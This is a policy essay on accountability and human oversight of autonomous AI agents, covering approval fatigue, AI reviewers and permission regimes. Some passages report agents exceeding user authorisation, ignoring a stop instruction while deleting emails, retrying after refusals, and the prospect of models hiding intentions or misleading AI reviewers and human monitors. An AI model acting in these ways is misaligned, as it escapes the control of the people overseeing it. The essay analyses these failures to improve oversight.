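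Firms must give named senior managers responsibility for each main area of the business and record it in a formal statement. The appointments need approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. A regulator can penalise a manager who fails to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. FCA rules also forbid employers from paying a manager's fine and forbid insurance against it, which keeps the manager's incentive to prevent breaches from weakening in the way Shavell described.

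The evidence that this changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. However, the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey collected opinions about behaviour without measuring harm. A stronger test would compare similar banks inside and outside the regime, as the study of German banks compared loans under two sets of rules. The UK has no comparison group outside the regime because all its banks joined on the same day.

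Fines against individuals have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case closest to AI agents involved Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without adequately checking them. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023. TSB had paid fines of £48.65 million.

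The small number of fines could mean that managers are careful because they fear a penalty, or that they have little to fear. Abarca's case at least shows that a manager can be held personally responsible for technology he bought from someone else, and most managers whose firms use agents also rely on technology bought from others.

### What "reasonable steps" means for an agent

In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance by Sheldon Mills. It describes five roles a person can have as the AI becomes more autonomous: an operator using AI as a tool, a collaborator, a consultant who decides after hearing the AI's recommendation, an approver, and an observer who monitors while the AI acts. *The Mills Review* concludes that the senior managers' rules work well in the first three roles, become harder to apply when people only approve, and come under real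 pressure when they only observe. If a bank used a version of the refund agent, its staff would have the last two roles, approving large refunds and observing small ones.

The review concludes that accountability in the observer's case "remains clear but harder to exercise". The manager is still named on the statement, but she may be unable to show that she had meaningful control. Mills suggests that better testing tools and less opaque models could help. He also sees personal accountability as a possible check on firms that might otherwise pursue growth regardless of the consequences and treat fines as worth paying.

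Parliament's Treasury Committee had already asked the FCA for guidance on how much assurance senior managers need about AI, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026). It also concluded that regulators were not doing enough to manage AI's risks, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported. The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury said it expected to decide during 2026 which AI and cloud suppliers to designate as critical. Designation would put the services they provide to finance under regulators' direct oversight. Senior managers can't inspect a developer's model themselves, so they would benefit if a regulator could.

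The FCA answered the committee in October with examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that managers should understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, seeking expert help where necessary. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and when problems appeared, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge decisions. The FCA also found that many firms were still investing too little in governance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These firms had been subject to the senior managers' rules for years, so personal accountability was evidently not enough to make all of them prepare.

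David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what regulators expect. Six days later, on 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Meanwhile, the government wants to make the wider regime less demanding. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes plans to take the certification rules out of legislation and let regulators reduce the number of senior roles that need their advance approval.

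Clearer guidance on "reasonable steps" could strengthen the manager's motive to reduce the risk, or misdirect it. The standard works much like the negligence rule, since a manager who has taken reasonable steps escapes a penalty even if the agent later causes harm. If the FCA expects her to test the agent's limits and find out what its supplier knows, the steps that protect her will also protect customers. But she can protect herself without doing either if the FCA accepts meeting minutes and training certificates instead.

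## Whether human oversight catches an agent's errors

Premise 6 of the bounding claim is that human oversight lets an agent's owner keep its risk low. Even a careful owner depends on somebody noticing when the agent is about to cause harm. In an Anthropic test of more than 1,000 people, fewer than one in seven rejected a plainly dangerous request, and participants did worse the longer they had been working. People are more useful for finding errors that repeat and for stopping an agent that has gone wrong.

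### Four forms of oversight

The retailer's staff could oversee the refund agent in four ways:

- Approval before each action: the agent prepares every refund, and an employee accepts or rejects it.
- Approval at set points: the agent works alone until it reaches a boundary, such as a refund above $100.
- Monitoring with the power to stop: a supervisor watches refunds as they go out and can halt the agent, but no refund waits for her.
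- Review afterwards: an auditor checks a sample of last week's refunds and has the agent's instructions changed if they caused errors.

Coding agents mostly ask for human approval at set points. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work freely. The agent needs approval to act outside it, and the user can approve either one action or every action of that type for the session. Some systems also let a person revise a proposed action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return an action to a person, who changes its details or adds missing context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

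### What an overseer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argued that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on these conditions, and counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. For the employee who approves large refunds, the conditions come down to five practical needs:

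- Information: she can see the customer's photograph and order history as well as the agent's summary.
- Competence: she knows what a doctored photograph looks like.
- Time: with 200 requests in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each.
- Authority: she can reject a refund without asking a manager who wants the queue cleared.
- Motive: her bonus does not depend on how fast she works.

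If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, gives the example of the British exam regulator Ofqual. In 2020 its grading algorithm gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

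### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The refund agent would probably fall outside this category, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would fall inside it. As Gardhouse and colleagues set out, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
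- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The article also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

These abilities match the needs for information, competence and authority fairly well, but the detailed duties fall on the provider. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for it to implement the provider's oversight measures. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

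Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that some of these abilities are achievable for agents. An automatic stop works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and there may be no safe state for the agent to stop in. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, stopping it could leave some customers in both and others in neither.

### How many errors people miss

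In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

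For agents, the main concern is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have already approved so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

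For an experiment by Anthropic, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

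The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most human approvals with an AI reviewer. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 participants without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

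Yan's test was easier than most real oversight. It required only about two and a half minutes of decisions, too short for much fatigue, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

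Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on each action individually. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under every design, so an owner cannot judge oversight by how in control the overseers say they feel.

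Sometimes a request for approval doesn't give the reviewer enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

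### A queue of 200 requests

Suppose the retailer's employee receives 200 requests a day for refunds above $100, and 1% of them, or two a day, are fraudulent. She catches 60% of the fraudulent ones when she is fresh and 20% when she is tired. These figures are only illustrative, although the first is close to Yan's result and the second is slightly better than the average in Anthropic's experiment. If she is fresh for the first half of the day and tired for the second, the number she approves is

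(1 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.8) = 1.2 a day.

Over a year of 250 working days, the results would be:

| Reviewer | Fraudulent refunds caught | Fraudulent refunds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh all day | 300 | 200 |
| Fresh for half the day | 200 | 300 |
| Tired all day | 100 | 400 |

In the middle case, she catches both fraudulent refunds on 12% of days (0.6 × 0.2), so at least one gets through on the other 88%. The retailer's log lists a human approval for every refund that gets through.

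The calculation assumes that fraud arrives evenly through the day, but a fraudster who knows about the queue could wait until late afternoon. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and an operator who no longer does the work gradually loses the skill needed to take over. The machine also tends to fail on the hardest cases, so the operator needs more skill than before despite having had less practice.

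Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall.

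At the retailer, the loss would show up gradually, because the first employees to review the agent's refunds would have handled thousands themselves, while their replacements might never have handled any.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could produce agents that write more confident summaries and leave out the details a reviewer would have questioned. This mechanism is plausible, but no experiment has yet demonstrated it.

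### Fewer approvals, better chosen

One remedy is to ask people to review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. A malicious action deep in the longer queue is likely to get past the reviewer. These results come from modelling, not from tests on human reviewers. Microsoft has similarly argued to the US government that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

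Suppose the retailer's software picks out the 20 riskiest refunds and pays the other 180 automatically. The employee now stays fresh and catches 60% of the fraud she sees. If the 20 include a share f of the two fraudulent refunds, she catches 2 × f × 0.6 a day. With the full queue she caught 0.8, so the short queue is better only if

1.2 × f > 0.8, or f > 2/3.

The change helps only if the software picks out at least two-thirds of the fraud. If the software picks out all of it, the number of fraudulent cases that get through falls from 1.2 a day to 0.8.

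Some evidence suggests that people look harder at less frequent, more important decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than safety, and approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer single steps than new users, but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

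*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make decisions about agents, suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. Current tools often treat all actions of one type as equally risky, even though deleting the only copy of a contract is much riskier than deleting a temporary file.

### Checking the reviewers

A deployer can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The retailer could add two fake fraudulent refunds to the queue each day, with payment disabled, and have 20 results after ten days. A reviewer who catches 60% of fraud would usually catch 8 to 16 of the 20, and one who catches 20% would usually catch 1 to 7, so the retailer could tell the two apart. Planted errors also make fraud less rare in the queue, which may help reviewers notice it.

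Response times and override rates (how often reviewers reject the agent's proposals) are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If an employee's rejections fall from 3% to 1%, she may be tired, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors can show which explanation is right. Mitchell and colleagues add that these measures amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on them without reviewing any better. An employee judged on response time could leave each request open for a minute before clicking "approve".

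An older experiment supports rotating reviewers between manual and automated work. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), had people monitor an automated engine display during a flight simulation. They detected few failures at first, but after doing the task by hand for ten minutes, they detected significantly more once the automation resumed. The retailer could similarly have reviewers spend part of each week handling refunds without the agent, which should also slow their loss of skill.

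Another remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their designs, such as asking people for their own decision first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction may well reject them.

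### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have the best measured results so far. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. People caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

The detection rate is lower for harder cases. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. If a refund reviewer missed the same 17%, about 85 fraudulent refunds a year would get through instead of 300. But nobody has shown that results from coding apply to refunds, and detecting a doctored photograph is a different task from reading a command.

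AI review also leaves people with far fewer decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's own use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary and would previously have needed a person's approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and asked the user about the other three. In separate tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour.

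Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can fail. Testers found ways to mislead it, and a model that hid its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. An AI reviewer may also miss the agent's errors, since different models often make the same mistakes. Anthropic reduces one form of the risk of the reviewer being misled by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

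Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for oversight by "natural persons". A deployer of a high-risk agent could therefore use an AI reviewer as a filter, but probably could not rely on it alone, even if tests showed that it caught far more errors than the deployer's staff did.

### Finding patterns and stopping the agent

A reviewer who misses most individual errors can still catch one that is repeated. If a tired reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each fraudulent refund, the chance that she misses ten from the same fraudster is 0.8^10, or about 11%. She will probably catch at least one, and can then search for the others and block the account. This calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If the fraudster supports every claim with fake photographs that are too good for her to detect, she will miss all ten.

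Grouping the records can avoid that problem. The 40 refunds in the earlier weekend fraud each looked ordinary, but a list sorted by bank account would have shown 40 payments to one person, without anyone having to judge a photograph. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight, in which people look at combined results over days or weeks and then change the system. This improves on approving refunds one at a time because the reviewer looks for something unusual in a summary instead of waiting for a rare error in a long queue.

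Anyone who finds a problem needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on its cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an agent tried another approach after a user had refused several requests, and the user could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The retailer can avoid depending on the agent's cooperation by having the payment company cancel the agent's access.

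Even a reliable stop takes time to use. If the refund agent issued a $100 refund by mistake every second, a supervisor who stopped it within five minutes would limit the loss to $30,000. If the same fault ran for ten hours on a Sunday with nobody watching, the loss would be $3.6 million. The daily limit of 500 refunds described earlier would reduce that to $50,000.

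## How requirements make autonomy lawful and approvable

Many rules require a reviewer but don't require her to catch an agent's errors, so her review can make the agent lawful even if she misses most of them. Some claim that governance requirements only permit the use of agents. In its basic form, this claim means that compliance is no evidence of lower risk. A stronger form adds that the requirements increase the number of agents in use, because they give officials and managers a way to approve agents they would otherwise have refused.

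The law often forbids an activity unless certain safeguards are in place, and an organisation that adds them may go ahead. How much protection the public gets depends on what the safeguards are and who checks them, and both vary widely between automated decisions, driverless cars, prescriptions and weapons.

### Automated decisions about people

Suppose the retailer has an agent that rejects job applicants without human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention,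 give their side and contest the decision.

An organisation can also avoid the rule by involving an employee in each decision, though regulators insist that the involvement must be more than token. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule even harder to avoid by holding that a credit score calculated by a company can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

The UK has since begun to allow more automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules, in force since 5 February 2026, that allow significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The retailer could therefore let its agent reject applicants without their consent, provided that it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have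 a person intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed.

No official approves these systems in advance. The retailer judges its own compliance. The regulator can later investigate, order the retailer to stop using the agent, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it usually acts only after somebody complains. The safeguards also depend on affected people using them. If the agent wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and 20 of them ask for a human review, the other 980 benefit only if the retailer uses those 20 cases to correct the agent.

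### Driverless vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be approved before use. The Transport Secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody watching the road. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and the government must publish safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues describe part of the scheme as effectively a driving test for the vehicle, and note that rules for autonomous machines generally focus on testing and certification before use.

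The Act also removes a legal obstacle to autonomy. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most offences arising from how it drives. Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, which must show it has the money and competence to bear it. This avoids the position of the Uber safety driver in Arizona, who was held responsible for software she had not designed.

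After authorisation, officials can demand information, investigate incidents and fine the company. They can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In June 2025, the government announced plans to pilot taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 and introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah went further by waiving its own legal requirements, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew patients' prescriptions.

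The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The system then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. These limits prevent it from making some of the most dangerous decisions, although the approved list of 191 drugs includes blood thinners and heart medicines.

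The conditions are set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. Human review shrinks as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
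| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a figure of 97%, but that counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

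Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase suffered a serious error, the rule of three would rule out only rates above 1.2%, which reveals little about rare harm. If there were still no serious errors after all 1,250 patients, the limit would be about one in 400. If the system then handled 10,000 renewals a month in phase 3 and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, a 5% sample would include, on average, one of these errors every two months, out of about 20.

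In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that the board's role was advisory, and that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the pilot missed safety benchmarks. The agreement allows either side to end the trial at any time for any reason. But the office that holds this power also approved the trial, and its job is to run such trials.

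The agreement also weakens one kind of ownership by protecting clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber, without dealing with the patient, from the state's usual professional discipline for the renewal. Patients can still sue Doctronic. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warned that vendors may make large changes after approval without the same scrutiny.

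The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list, and in October it approved three more companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes systems that plan pelvic floor therapy, renew prescriptions and treat acne. The acne system, from Nolla Health, writes new prescriptions, which Doctronic's system may not do. A doctor checks prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

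Critics of permission would predict this expansion, but the checking also improved. The licensing board met Nolla before approval and chose the doctor who oversees its reviews. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators. A draft bill that officials posted on 24 November would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of each patient's specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

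### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department had no earlier ban on autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It allows them if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target, because a commander could exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where to use the weapon and for how long.

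The directive requires realistic testing. A weapon that cannot stay within its set limits must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when military need is urgent.

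All of these officials work for the department that wants the weapon. Congress has required annual reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, but the directive gives no outside body the power to withdraw approval. The directive does address Mello's worry about later changes by requiring a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets come to differ substantially from those the officials approved.

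### Agents that need no permission

Most agents in the EU need no comparable approval. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the justice system. The refund agent is not high-risk because it meets neither condition.

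A provider's intended use is hard to establish for an agent that can do almost any office task. A provider might forbid customers to use its agent for hiring while advertising how well it reads CVs. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, general-purpose systems would count as high-risk unless the provider excluded high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

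A provider that properly excludes high-risk uses can avoid both the duties for high-risk systems and the duty to help a customer who takes them on. If a retailer adapts the agent for hiring, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on those duties. The original provider would normally have to supply documents, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use. The retailer could therefore have to control a risk without the information it needs.

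The EU has postponed even the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the retailer can use an agent to screen job applicants without meeting the Act's requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The postponement counts against the stronger permission claim. The AI Act did not make the hiring agent lawful, because companies could already use it, and the coming duties will add conditions to that use. A requirement can increase the use of agents only where something was stopping people from using them. In Utah the obstacle was the law, while inside a company it may be a cautious risk committee. Once a policy lists the controls an agent should have, the committee might approve one it would otherwise have rejected. Singapore's framework could have this effect, since its last step is for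 the organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How oversight can legitimise a faulty system

The classic statement of the critics' case is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems easier to adopt.

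One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but let judges consider its scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it must never change a sentence and needs to be accurate if it does. He thinks the court should have examined the program more closely, but the judge's discretion made it seem safe enough to use.

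Oversight rules can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, who were at fault but had not decided to buy the system. He had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that government agencies be required to justify a high-stakes algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the decision, and that experiments support any planned human oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the city council's approval.

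His alternative still allows algorithms to be approved, so he objects only to approving them too easily. Under his proposal, the agency can't use an algorithm unless it proves that oversight works. Democratic approval adds legitimacy and a real chance that a system will be refused, but a council can still approve a popular but unreliable one. The proposal also covers only public bodies, so no elected council would review a retailer's refund agent.

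### Fewer errors per task, more harm in total

Governance can make each task safer and still increase the total harm. The refund agent began with an expected loss of $200 a day, from 1,000 requests, an error rate of one in 200 and a loss of $40 per error. Suppose new controls halve the error rate to one in 400. The retailer's risk committee is impressed and lets the agent handle three times as many requests. The expected harm is now

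3,000 × 1/400 × $40 = $300 a day.

Each request is half as likely to go wrong, but total harm has risen by half. In general, halving the error rate reduces total harm only if the number of tasks less than doubles. A risk assessment that reports only errors per task will show the lower error rate but miss the rise in total harm.

But the calculation leaves out what happened to the extra 2,000 requests before. If employees handled them and got one in 100 wrong, their errors cost $800 a day, and the combined loss was $1,000. Giving the work to the agent then cuts that loss by 70%. If nobody handled them before, harm has increased, but more customers may also be getting refunds they are owed.

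The same question arises in Utah, where patients can suffer if nobody renews their medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Preventing a small number of these deaths would justify a few minor errors in the trial. But about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found vulnerabilities that a malicious user might exploit.

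A regulator can control the total by limiting volume as well as error rates. The retailer's limit of 500 refunds a day does this by keeping the maximum payout at $50,000, even if a third set of 1,000 requests arrives. Doctronic's agreement limits the number of patients in the first two phases but not in the last, when doctors check the smallest share of renewals.

### The case for not building some agents

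In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argue that no set of conditions would be enough for the most autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. Higher up, the model chooses tools and decides when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code without limits that people have set in advance.

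They argued that the risks to people grow with each transfer of control, and that the benefits of full autonomy do not justify them. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People checked other warning systems and found no attack. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone could check.

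This argument avoids the weakness Green found in oversight rules, because a poor safeguard cannot legitimize a system that nobody builds. Its main difficulty is deciding which systems it covers. Coding agents now write and run code all day, but often inside a sandbox with no access to anything valuable, so the danger depends on what the code can reach as well as on whether the agent can write it. The argument is strong for an agent that could launch missiles or change its own permissions, but much weaker for one that can lose at most $50,000 of its owner's money, however freely it chooses its steps.

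The alternative the paper favours, agents that leave people some control, may be little safer if those people approve nearly everything.

### When a licence limits risk

Permission for an AI agent limits risk when the requirements affect harm, someone independent checks that they are met, and that person can refuse or withdraw permission. Driving licences work in a similar way. They allow people to drive on public roads, but the test can keep dangerous drivers off the road because it examines how they drive, an independent examiner conducts it, and some candidates fail. A court can also take the licence away.

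The four legal schemes meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Scheme | Do the requirements affect harm? | Who checks? | Can permission be refused or withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK automated decisions | Partly, mostly after the decision | The organisation, then perhaps the regulator | No prior approval, but the regulator can order a stop |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, vehicles must drive safely | The government, before and after approval | Yes |
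| Utah's prescription trial | Yes, through drug limits and medical review | At first the company's doctors and the office running the trial | Yes, at any time |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, through testing and limits on use | Senior officials in the same department | Yes, but only by the department, which can also waive the review |

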